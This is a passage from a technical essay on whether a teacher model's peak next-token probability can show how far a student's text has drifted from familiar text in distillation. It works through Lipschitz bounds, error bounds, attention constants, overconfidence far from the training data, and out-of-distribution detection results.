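Low peaks at these positions don't seem to be a sign of trouble either. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at the high-entropy positions, which raises the peak there, the model's scores fell by more than when they lowered it everywhere else. They tested a model sampling its own text rather than a teacher grading a student's, but the result suggests that a good teacher should be unsure at some points in a derivation. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) cites a similar finding from distillation research, that high teacher entropy can reflect a harmless variety of solutions as well as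 unproductive uncertainty.

A low peak can also reflect a choice that barely affects the mathematics. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the next-token distribution into three choices: whether to write a connective or formatting token, which one to write, and what to write otherwise. Here is an invented example of how this affects the peak:

| Position | "So" | "Thus" | "12" | "7" | Peak |
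|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sentence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| Middle of a calculation | about 0 | about 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

At the start of the sentence, the teacher is uncertain whether to use a connective but certain of the number. In the middle of the calculation, it is split almost evenly between two numbers, yet its peak probability is higher than at the start of the sentence. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that such reversals occur for entropy under a wide range of conditions. They attribute 26 to 41% of the highest-entropy positions to connectives and formatting in models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, compared with 0 to 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families.

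Comparing candidates at the same position removes only some of this variation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raw confidence depends on factors such as how common a token is and how hard the text is to continue, and they subtract the average peak over the candidates to cancel these effects. But each candidate leads to a different prefix with its own anchor. Suppose a student could write either "side" or "hypot", and the vocabulary splits "hypotenuse" into "hypot" and "enuse". After "hypot", the teacher's next peak will be close to 1, because only one ending makes sense. After "side", the sentence could continue in many ways, so the peak might be 0.40. The teacher could be perfectly familiar with both prefixes, yet subtracting the same average from both peaks doesn't change the difference between them.

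Averaging over many positions should help more. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that the entropy at a single token fluctuates too much to represent a model's overall state. The bound still holds after averaging, because if every drop is at most β times its distance, the average drop is at most β times the average distance. If student text and familiar text contain similar mixtures of word endings, formulas and connectives, a lower average peak on the student text is reasonable evidence of distance, though a high average still isn't evidence of closeness.

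### The missing premise

To infer closeness from high confidence, one needs a guarantee that the peak falls as the prefix moves away from X_T. The simplest version is a minimum fall of α per unit of distance, where α is greater than zero. Write Δ for the drop from the anchor's peak to the student's. The new premise and the Lipschitz condition together give

α · d(x, X_T) ≤ Δ ≤ β · d(x, X_T)

Dividing the left inequality by α and the right one by β puts limits on the distance from both sides:

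Δ/β ≤ d(x, X_T) ≤ Δ/α

The upper limit is what the argument was missing. Keep β at 0.1 and both anchors at 0.95, and compare two possible values of α:

| Peak | Drop | Distance if α = 0.02 | Distance if α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 3.5 to 17.5 | 3.5 to 35 |

With α = 0.02 the ranges don't overlap, so the prefix with the higher peak must be closer. With α = 0.01 they overlap between 3.5 and 5, and the more confident prefix could be at 5 while the other is at 3.5. In general, the ranking is certain only if the greatest possible distance for the smaller drop is less than the least possible distance for the larger one:

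0.05/α < 0.35/β, which means β/α < 7

The 7 is the ratio of the two drops. The condition is stricter when the two peaks are closer together. For peaks of 0.90 and 0.85, the drops are 0.05 and 0.10, so β/α would have to be below 2. This means the peak would have to fall at a nearly constant rate in every direction away from X_T.

Uncertainty about the anchors' peaks makes the condition stricter again. Suppose we know only that each anchor's peak is between 0.90 and 0.99. The drop could be as large as 0.09 for the prefix with a peak of 0.90 and as small as 0.30 for the prefix with a peak of 0.60, so β/α would have to be below 3.3. If the anchors' peaks could be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.99, the second drop could be zero, and no value of α would guarantee the ranking.

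The premise is also very demanding, because it requires every prefix outside X_T to have a lower peak than its anchor. Suppose the anchor of the bizarre paragraph ending in "2 + 2 =" is an ordinary text with the same ending, 20 units away, and the teacher's peak is above 0.99 after both. The drop is then less than 0.01, so α must be below 0.0005. With β at 0.1, β/α would be above 200, and a prefix with a drop of 0.90 wouldn't be guaranteed to be farther from its anchor than one with a drop of 0.005.

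A fixed α also limits how far any prefix can be from X_T. Since the drop is always less than 1, the distance must be less than 1/α, or 50 units when α is 0.02. But edit distance can grow without limit as unusual text gets longer, so no positive α could work for all prefixes.

Optimisation theory has a name for this kind of premise. An error bound is an upper limit on the distance from a point to a set of solutions, based on a quantity that is easy to compute. Kruger (2015), in *Perturbation of error bounds*, traces the theory to work by Hoffman on linear functions. *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2026) gives the general form

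dist(x, S) ≤ τ · r(x)^γ

where S is the set of solutions and the residual r(x) measures how badly x violates the conditions that define S. For linear equations and inequalities, Hoffman proved that a constant τ always exists with γ = 1, so a small residual does guarantee a small distance. As *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2026) puts it, error bounds "convert residual control into geometric distance control". In the teacher's case the residual would be the drop Δ, with τ = 1/α.

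Other functions can have weaker error bounds. If the condition is x² = 0, the residual is x² and the only solution is 0. The distance is therefore the square root of the residual, and γ is 1/2. A residual of 0.0001 corresponds to a distance of 0.01, which is a hundred times as large. A teacher could similarly satisfy a curved version of the premise, in which confidence barely falls at first as distance from the competent region grows.

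Kruger also distinguishes global error bounds, which hold everywhere, from local ones, which hold only near a given solution. A local bound for the teacher would be easier to satisfy but of little use here, because applying it would require already knowing that the prefix is close to X_T.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) state a related premise in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy, is a monotonic function of the input's distance from the training data. They use the average squared distance to the data rather than the distance to the nearest member. If the function is strictly increasing, ranking inputs by uncertainty also ranks them exactly by distance, without having to account for anchors. A teacher's peak can't meet this standard if X_T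 is its own text and d is the distance to the nearest member, because Qwen3-8B's peaks vary widely across its own answers, which are all at distance zero.

To make a network distance-aware, Liu, Lin and colleagues first require the distance between the hidden states of any two inputs to be at least L₁ times and at most L₂ times the distance between the inputs, where L₁ is above zero. The lower bound stops the network from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same hidden state.

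That condition alone wouldn't be enough to make peak probability track distance. Two hidden states can be far apart and still produce the same peak, as when the teacher's 0.83 moves from "6" to "10". They therefore also replace the usual output layer with one whose uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. In an ordinary classifier, they explain, confidence depends on the hidden state's distance from the decision boundaries, and an input can be far from both those boundaries and the training data.

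## Whether language models satisfy the Lipschitz condition

The bound connecting a drop in peak probability to distance depends on the Lipschitz condition, which Liu and colleagues assume in their proof without giving a value for β. Whether a language model satisfies the condition depends on how the distance d is defined. Under some definitions, every language model satisfies it, but with a β too large to be useful.

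### Kinds of Lipschitz condition

A function is globally Lipschitz if one constant limits its slope everywhere. The function x² isn't, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Between −3 and 3 it is Lipschitz with constant 6, the steepest slope in that range. Its local constant at a point is its steepness there, which is 2 at x = 1. Averaging the steepness over a distribution of inputs gives 3 if x is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3. Liu and colleagues state the global version, in which the same β applies to any two prefixes.

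The optimisation sense of "β-smooth", a Lipschitz gradient, is a different condition:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x − y‖

By this definition, neither smoothness nor the Lipschitz condition implies the other. The function x² is smooth with β = 2 but isn't globally Lipschitz. The function |x| is Lipschitz with constant 1 but isn't smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

Distillation research uses the word in both senses. *Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose between several teachers at each token. It uses the smoothness of the training loss, as a function of the student's parameters, to compare how many updates the student needs to get close to each teacher. The condition in Liu and colleagues' proof is about how the teacher's predictions change with the text, and does not involve the teacher's gradient.

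Text also differs from the x in these examples because it comes in whole tokens. A prefix can't change by less than one token, so slopes and gradients are defined only once the model has turned the tokens into vectors.

### True for every model under edit distance

If d is edit distance, every language model, even one with random weights, satisfies the Lipschitz condition with β = 1. This is because two different prefixes are at least one edit apart, and no token's probability can change by more than 1.

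With β = 1 the bound isn't useful. If the peak drops by 0.35, the student's prefix is at least 0.35 edits from the in-distribution set. Because edits come in whole numbers, this only means that the prefix isn't in the set, and any other positive drop implies the same.

The bound would be more informative if β were 0.1, as in the earlier examples, but then no single edit could change any token's probability by more than 0.1. Inserting "not" before "a" in the prompt "17 is a prime number. True or false? Answer:" should make a competent teacher move almost all its probability from "True" to "False". If the probability of "True" falls from 0.97 to 0.02, β must be at least 0.95. Changing one digit has the same effect, since "12" should follow "7 + 5 =" but not "7 + 6 =". The condition covers all pairs of prefixes, so one such pair is enough to rule out a small β. A better teacher needs a larger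 β, because its probabilities shift more when an edit changes the correct answer.

In both examples the peak stays high and only the favoured token changes, which a condition on the peak alone would allow. But the peak can also change a lot after one token. To show that looking one step ahead is informative, Liu and colleagues construct a teacher with a three-token vocabulary whose peak is close to 1 after one candidate and 1/3 after the other two. The candidates lead to prefixes one edit apart, so even the constant for the peak alone must be at least about 2/3. With a larger vocabulary, the same construction pushes this lower bound towards 1.

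So the reward is most informative where one token changes the teacher's confidence a lot, which is where the bound is least informative.

Edit distance also leaves little for the reward to measure. If two prefixes are one edit apart, their distances from the in-distribution set can differ by at most one edit, because one edit turns either prefix into the other, and the same edits then reach the set. If an answer is thousands of edits from any in-distribution text, choosing the better candidate would bring it at most one edit closer than choosing the other.

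Dividing the edit distance by the length of the text doesn't help, because a smaller distance requires a proportionally larger β to allow the same change. Inserting "not" into a 5,000-token prefix would be a distance of 1/5,000, so β would have to be at least 4,750 to allow a change of 0.95.

### From embeddings to probabilities

A finer distance might avoid this problem. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. For two prefixes of the same length, d could be the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, taken over all positions. Replacing a word with a near-synonym might then produce a much smaller distance than replacing it with an unrelated word.

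Comparing prefixes position by position works badly when their lengths differ. Inserting "not" near the start shifts every later token by one position, so two almost identical texts would be far apart. An anchor prefix could easily have a different length from the student's, so the distance would need a rule for aligning them.

Even for prefixes of equal length, the condition can hold trivially. The vocabulary is finite, so if no two tokens share an embedding, there is a minimum distance between token embeddings. If that distance is 0.5, any two different prefixes are at least 0.5 apart, and β = 2 works for every model that uses these embeddings. To learn anything about a particular teacher, one has to show that a smaller β also works.

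The usual way to find such a constant is to follow a change in the input through the network. If one function has constant 3 and the next has constant 2, applying both has a constant of at most 6. For a language model, this gives

β ≤ ½ · max ‖w_v‖ · L

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers, taken together, that turn the embeddings into the final hidden state. The logit for each token v is the dot product of that hidden state with row w_v of the output matrix, so when the hidden state changes, no logit changes by more than the size of that change times the length of the longest row. The ½ comes from softmax at temperature 1.

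Many papers took the Lipschitz constant of softmax to be 1, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that it is ½ for a family of norms, and that no smaller constant works. In the maximum norm, which the bound uses, a change of small size ε moves no logit by more than ε. The probability p of one token then rises most when its logit rises by ε and all the others fall by ε. This raises p by about 2p(1 − p)ε, and 2p(1 − p) is at most ½, its value at p = 0.5.

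At a peak probability of 0.99, the same expression gives only about 0.02, so small changes in the logits barely affect a confident prediction. Softmax is therefore the smallest obstacle to satisfying the Lipschitz condition.

The layers are much harder to control. Most of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists of residual blocks, which add their result to their input: x + h(x). If the branch h has constant K, the block has a constant of at most 1 + K. A branch with constant 1 allows a doubling at every block, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out. After 32 blocks the bound is

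2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

Transformers usually have two residual blocks per layer, one for attention and one for a small feed-forward network, so the bound on β for a 32-layer model would be 2⁶⁴. Even with β at 4.3 billion (about 2³²), a drop of 0.35 in the maximum next-token probability would prove a distance of at least about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

The doubling does happen if each branch returns its input, but the product can also be far larger than the true constant. Suppose each branch returns −½x. Its constant is ½, so the rule gives a bound of 1.5 per block and about 431,000 after 32 blocks. But each block halves its input, so the true constant after 32 blocks is less than one billionth. The bound is too large because the rule adds the sizes of the two terms even when they partly cancel. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of compressed language models, calls the product of layer constants a "significantly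 *loose*" upper bound.

*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses this layer-by-layer method to argue that a whole transformer is Lipschitz in its embeddings. The argument covers normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size by dividing by the spread of its entries. These layers are very steep where the spread is close to zero. Implementations normally add a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.00001, the layer's Lipschitz constant is finite but can still be about 316. The argument also needs a limit on the size of the inputs, because of attention.

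### Attention and the length of the text

Attention lets each token's vector take in information from the others. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies each vector by a learned matrix and computes a score from the dot product of the results. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights, and the output for that token is a weighted average of the vectors, multiplied by another learned matrix.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The proof uses a token whose vector is zero, so all its scores are zero and it gives every token the same weight. A small change to its vector shifts the weights towards some of the other tokens, and the output changes faster the more spread out the other tokens' vectors are.

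Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, R and −R, and all the learned multipliers are 1. The output for the first token is the average of the three, 0. If the first token's value increases slightly from 0, its output changes at a rate of (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 when R is 1, 67 when R is 10 and 6,667 when R is 100. The rate grows without limit as R increases, so no single Lipschitz constant works for every R.

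In real models, normalisation layers keep each vector entering attention within a radius that depends only on the model's parameters, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) explains. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the lack of a global Lipschitz constant as no great limitation in practice, since a finite input space is bounded. A constant therefore exists for these inputs, but it may be too large for the bound to be informative.

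The constant also depends on the length of the text. Castin and colleagues prove that it grows at most like √n for n tokens within a fixed radius. This includes the masked attention that text generators use, where a token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens. The growth comes from tokens that many others attend to. A small change to one such token changes many outputs, and the Euclidean length of n equal changes is √n times that of one.

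They also measured local constants in individual attention layers of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, using extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. At 100 tokens, the matrix of partial derivatives for one layer is 76,800 by 76,800, with nearly 6 billion entries. To avoid writing it out, they started with a random vector and repeatedly multiplied it by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the layer stretches most.

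On ordinary text, the local Lipschitz constant mostly grew like the fourth root of the text length n, while on inputs designed to be difficult it grew like √n. In the trained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed √n even on ordinary text, apparently because the model's normalised vectors got larger in longer texts, so the radius wasn't fixed.

Liu and colleagues train on a reasoning model's answers of up to 39,000 tokens, 390 times as long as the longest extract. If the trends continued that far, one layer's constant would grow by a factor of 4.4 under the fourth root and almost 20 under √n, and the product over layers would compound this. However, 100 tokens is a short range to extrapolate from. The √n also counts changes at every position, whereas the next-token prediction uses only the final layer's output at the last position. The growth in β might therefore be smaller, though the earlier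 layers' outputs at other positions still affect that output.

Other work also focuses on local constants. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a new local bound for individual attention blocks, partly because working locally takes less computation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* collects several such bounds, all of which apply only near a given input or within a fixed radius. A bound for one block doesn't solve the problem of multiplying bounds through the network.

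Kim and colleagues propose changing the attention formula instead. Their version scores pairs of tokens by the distance between their vectors rather than the dot product, and it sets two of the learned matrices equal. It has a global Lipschitz constant for any fixed sequence length, but this guarantee doesn't apply to a teacher that uses standard attention.

### Transformers with enforced constants

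Newhouse and colleagues tried to enforce a Lipschitz constant by design. They capped the size of the weight matrices after every training step and removed the normalisation layers. They also changed the residual blocks so that, in a model with N blocks, each block outputs (N − 1)/N of its input plus 1/N of its branch. If the branch has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the block, and the constant no longer doubles with each block.

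They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text and measured how often the most likely next token was the right one:

| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Next-token accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tightest cap | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest cap, four times as much text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

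The model with a useful Lipschitz bound was much worse at predicting text than the model that matched ordinary training, whose bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to mean anything in practice. This doesn't show that good language models must be extremely steep, because the bound assumes the worst case at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues measured small internal values on a batch of 393,000 tokens, which they take as a sign that the model operates far from that worst case. Nobody knows how much of the gap in accuracy would remain with a tighter bound.

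In a smaller experiment, they compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate but had very different upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, 15.2 and 7,618.8. On unaltered images, the classifier with the lower bound gave the correct class a lower probability on average. As they altered the images more strongly to cause mistakes, that probability fell slowly in the first classifier and sharply in the second. A classifier with a small constant should behave this way near familiar inputs. However, they chose the alterations to fool the classifiers, and a student's text may drift in directions that lower the teacher's confidence much less.

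### The local assumption in HDPO

*HDPO* (Ding, March 2026) also uses a Lipschitz condition to analyse distillation, as Liu and colleagues do. The method distils a model into itself on mathematics problems where all of the model's attempts fail. The model acts as the teacher when its prompt includes the correct solution, and as the student when it is given only the problem.

Ding assumes that the logits are Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs, with constant L_θ. Write Δ for the distance between the prompt with the solution and the prompt without it. No logit can then differ by more than L_θ · Δ between the two, and it follows that

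KL(teacher ‖ student) ≤ (L_θ · Δ)² / 2

This assumption implies Liu and colleagues' condition on the same inputs, with β = L_θ/2, because softmax contributes a factor of ½. The assumption is also harder to satisfy with a small constant. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so β = 1 always works under edit distance, but differences between logits have no such limit.

Ding justifies the Lipschitz condition by arguing that neural networks are normally Lipschitz on bounded domains. For transformers, Ding cites Kim and colleagues, along with the result that a layer's local Lipschitz constant grows like √n. Kim and colleagues note that standard attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, but the upper bound they derive is for their own version of attention. Ding's proof, like Liu and colleagues', also doesn't specify the distance, even though the two prompts here always have different lengths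 because only one contains the solution.

Ding acknowledges that L_θ can be large, since the constants multiply across layers. With L_θ at 4.3 billion and Δ at 0.5, the bound on the divergence would be about 2 × 10¹⁸. He argues that this doesn't matter, because the purpose of the bound is a comparison. If the teacher were a different model, the bound would be

(L_θ · Δ + M)² / 2

where M is the largest difference between the two models' logits on the teacher's prompt. The extra term makes this bound larger whatever the value of L_θ.

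But a larger upper bound doesn't mean a larger divergence. Suppose a separate teacher that has seen the solution produces exactly the logits that the student produces without it. The divergence is then zero, which is less than for almost any self-distilled teacher, but the separate teacher's bound is still larger. Liu and colleagues make a similar mistake when they compare two candidates by their bounds. Ding's first inequality is sound, though, because it infers similar outputs from close inputs, which the Lipschitz condition allows.

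### A condition for most pairs of prefixes

A global constant has to cover every possible pair of prefixes, including pairs that no student would ever produce. A more realistic condition would cover most of the pairs that matter:

Pr( ‖P_x − P_y‖∞ ≤ β · d(x, y) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is a random prefix from the student's answers, y is the familiar prefix it is compared with, and δ is the share of exceptions allowed, such as 5%. This condition could hold with a moderate β even if inserting "not" in the wrong place breaks the global version, as long as such pairs are rare.

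Checking the Lipschitz condition requires first choosing a distance between texts. One option is the distance between the teacher's final hidden states. The condition then holds for every pair of texts, and β is at most half the length of the longest row of the output matrix, which anyone with the weights can compute without analyzing the earlier layers. However, two very different texts can have nearly the same final hidden state, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that the texts are similar. A distance from a separate model that measures similarity of meaning would partly avoid this problem, but β would then have to be estimated from data.

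To estimate β for δ = 0.05, one could let the student answer many problems, cut each answer at a random point, and pair the resulting prefix with the nearest prefix from a stored set of the teacher's own answers. The teacher then computes a next-token distribution for each prefix. For each pair, one would divide the largest difference in any token's probability by the distance between the prefixes. The 95th percentile of these ratios is the estimate. This method doesn't require generating continuations or having an answer key.

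*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates Lipschitz constants in roughly this way, though for a different purpose. It computes ratios for 100 or 1,000 pairs of data samples and reports their average and maximum, noting that the true constant is the maximum. *Fitting Is Not Enough* describes measuring the local slope at sampled inputs instead. The steepest slope in the sample is a lower limit on the global constant. Pairs seem better for comparing prefixes, because a local slope reflects changes to the embeddings that are smaller than any token replacement would produce.

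The sample doesn't have to be huge. If 59 independent pairs all have ratios below some value, one can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such pairs do, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same confidence about 99% of pairs requires 299. A thousand cuts in a single answer would not give independent pairs, because they would share most of their text, so using one cut per problem would be safer.

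An average ratio is easier to estimate but less informative. If it is 0.05, then at most 10% of pairs can have a ratio above 0.5, because a larger share would alone push the average above 0.05. Candidates for the same position would need a separate estimate because they differ in one token, so their distances are small, and a β that covers most pairs of whole answers could fail for most pairs of candidates. The estimate would also go out of date during training as the student's outputs change.

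Even with a good estimate, a large drop in confidence may not be reliable evidence of distance. Suppose the condition holds for 950 of 1,000 pairs, and 60 pairs show a drop of more than 0.35. In the 50 exceptions, the teacher's output changed by an unusually large amount for the distance, so all 50 could easily be among those 60. The bound would then hold for 95% of pairs overall but for only 10 of the 60 where someone would want to use it. One would have to check the ratios separately among the pairs with large drops.

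## Why a smooth model can still be confident far from its data

Even if a teacher satisfied the Lipschitz condition with a small β, its confidence could still rise as the text became less familiar. A model with one number as its input and two possible answers shows how. It gives the first answer a probability of

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and the second answer the rest. Suppose its training data all lie between −1 and 1. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, its value at x = 0, so the model satisfies the condition with β = ¼.

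| x | Distance from the data | Peak probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.99995 |

For x = 10, the nearest familiar input is 1. The probability of the first answer differs by 0.269 between the two, well below the ¼ × 9 = 2.25 that the smoothness condition allows. Yet every input outside the data has a higher maximum probability than every input inside it. A detector that treated a low maximum probability as a sign of unfamiliarity would rank every pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 0.

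The example is realistic because logistic regression, a standard statistical method, produces models of this form. If the first answer is right with frequency σ(x) for x between −1 and 1, no model can do better in that range. But the data contain no evidence about x = 10, where the model continues the trend. That would be reasonable if x were the rating gap between two chess players and the model predicted the winner, but wrong if x were the amount of water a plant gets and the model predicted its survival, because too much water kills a plant.

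### Networks that become certain far from the data

Many neural networks make high-confidence predictions far from their training data in almost every direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for classifiers built from linear layers and ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

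As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of its input. The finitely many units divide the input space into finitely many regions, with one linear function in each. An input that moves straight outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others grows without limit, and the maximum softmax probability approaches 1.

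Suppose that α times some input has the logits 0.2α + 1 and 0.1α + 3 once α is at least 10. The gap between them is 0.1α − 2:

| α | Gap | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0.731 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.9997 |

The peak falls at first, so a test that stopped at α = 20 would suggest that confidence decreases with distance.

The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the outer regions, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Raising the temperature to 2 doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data, because the gap between logits still grows without limit after it is halved. Smoothness doesn't prevent it either, since all these networks are already globally Lipschitz: a continuous function with finitely many linear pieces has a maximum slope.

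Hein and colleagues also describe a model that behaves in the opposite way, the radial basis function (RBF) network. Each training example adds to the logits an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Their formula gives the distance at which this happens. For example, with ten classes, contributions that shrink like e^(−distance²), and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, the network gives each class a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 when an input is more than 2.64 units from every training example.

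Equivalently, any input with a peak above 0.11 must be within 2.64 units of a training example. Liu and colleagues infer closeness from a teacher's confidence, so their argument needs a guarantee of this kind, although this one doesn't rank the inputs within that distance. Hein and colleagues called proving something similar for neural networks a very important open problem. As a remedy, they trained a classifier to give equal probabilities on noise images, which also lowered its confidence on real images from unrelated datasets.

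### Final normalisation in language models

The ReLU theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large and that the network is linear far from the origin. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It doesn't apply directly to transformer language models either, because their token embeddings come from a finite table and their attention and normalisation layers aren't piecewise linear.

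There is also a more specific obstacle. Virtually all widely used language models normalise the final hidden state just before computing the logits, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain. The usual layer divides the state h by the root mean square of its d entries, which gives it a length of almost exactly √d, whatever its length was before. The logit for token k is then, in the form given by *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) and without its constant term,

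z_k = √d · w_k · (h / ‖h‖)

where w_k is the token's row of the output matrix, adjusted for the layer's learned weights. Multiplying h by 10 changes nothing, because h/‖h‖ depends only on the direction of h. A hidden state can therefore move outwards without limit while the peak stays the same, whereas in a ReLU classifier the peak would approach 1.

This limits the logits but still allows very high confidence. If d is 4,096 and w_k has length 0.5, the logit for token k can be anywhere between −32 and 32. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the top token reaches a probability of 0.99 if its logit exceeds the others by about 16.5, assuming the others are all equal. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) notes that weights can keep growing during ordinary training and make the logits very large, which is why developers often add a penalty on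 their size.

*nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that also normalises the output vectors. If the output vectors and the hidden state all have length 1, every logit is between −1 and 1, and the maximum next-token probability over 150,000 tokens can't exceed about 0.00005. The model has to scale up its logits to make confident predictions, so normalisation alone doesn't determine how confident a usable model will be.

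Normalisation does not make confidence fall with distance either. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, so after normalisation it lies on a circle. Three tokens have output vectors pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and each logit is 4 times the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and that token's vector. If familiar text produces hidden states near 60°, the model gives the first two tokens a probability of about 0.50 each. Confidence reaches its maximum at 240°, the point farthest from the familiar states, where the third token has a probability of 0.995. This happens even though the logits never exceed 4 and the probabilities change smoothly.

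Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but the same reasoning applies. *Traveling Words* (2023) describes the output probabilities as depending on where the hidden state lies on a sphere. Some parts of the sphere are close to one token's vector and others lie between several, and normalisation does not force unfamiliar prefixes to land between several. Movements of equal size across the sphere also change the logits by different amounts, because the output matrix amplifies some directions more than others, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains.

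### Peak probability as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

If the architecture doesn't guarantee that confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, it may still tend to. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made the classifier's highest probability the standard starting point for this kind of detection. They trained classifiers for images and text, ran them on familiar test data and on data from elsewhere, and measured how well the peak separated the two:

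| Task and training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average peak on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups, by subject | Five other newsgroups | 0.75 | 0.65 |
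| Newspaper text, part of speech of each word | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Newspaper text, part of speech of each word | Blog posts | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The noise result shows why we have to compare peaks with each other rather than judge them by their absolute values. The digit classifier gave pure noise an average peak of 0.91, but it usually gave real digits a higher one, so ranking inputs by their peaks was still mostly correct. A cutoff chosen for digits would also be far too strict for film reviews.

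Labelling parts of speech is the task most like a teacher's, because the model makes a separate prediction for every word in its context. It also has two of the three lowest scores in the table. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that the blog posts were unusually close in style to the newspaper text, which makes them hard for a detector to distinguish. A student's derivation might be similarly hard, since most of its words and formulas will look like the teacher's.

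Hendrycks and Gimpel's score of 0.95 on product reviews seems at odds with the 0.58 that Arora and colleagues found when they tested a film-review classifier on business reviews, but the classifiers differed. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simple linear model that averages word vectors, and its low average maximum probability of 0.62 suggests that it detected little useful evidence in the product reviews. Arora and colleagues' classifier handled the business reviews well. A capable teacher is probably more like their classifier, at least on text that is odd but sound.

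Later tests on larger image models were less encouraging. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) set the cutoff for each of 14 models so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 66.5% of unfamiliar images passed too. Given 1,000 images of each kind, such a filter would accept 950 familiar and 665 unfamiliar ones, so about 41% of the accepted images would be unfamiliar. On one test set, 83% of unfamiliar images passed with a small model and 56% with the largest. The paper also found very high error rates for BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

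Some detectors use the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the maximum probability. Logits of 4 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 14 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences. The energy score uses the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, so it differs between the two cases. But in the tests on the 14 image models, energy, entropy and the largest logit still let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the maximum softmax probability "a useful baseline rather than a sufficient safety mechanism".

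*AP-OOD* (2026) compares detectors on a small general-purpose language model, Pythia-160M, and five kinds of unfamiliar text, including tweets, clinical text and posts from the forum 4chan:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 |
| Distance to the nearest stored texts | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.68 |
| AP-OOD, which pools the tokens with attention | 0.87 |

Mahalanobis distance scored 0.35 on the 4chan posts, worse than guessing, although it had clearly beaten perplexity in Ren and colleagues' tests on models trained for one narrow task. This fits the concern that a single centre poorly describes the varied training text of a general-purpose model.

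The comparison doesn't include the highest next-token probability, and perplexity is no substitute for it, so we don't know how well that probability would have done. The classifier results make it plausible that the highest probability is lower, on average, on many kinds of unfamiliar text. But those classifiers choose among a few fixed labels, while a language model's highest probability already varies widely within familiar text.

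### Distance awareness and feature collapse

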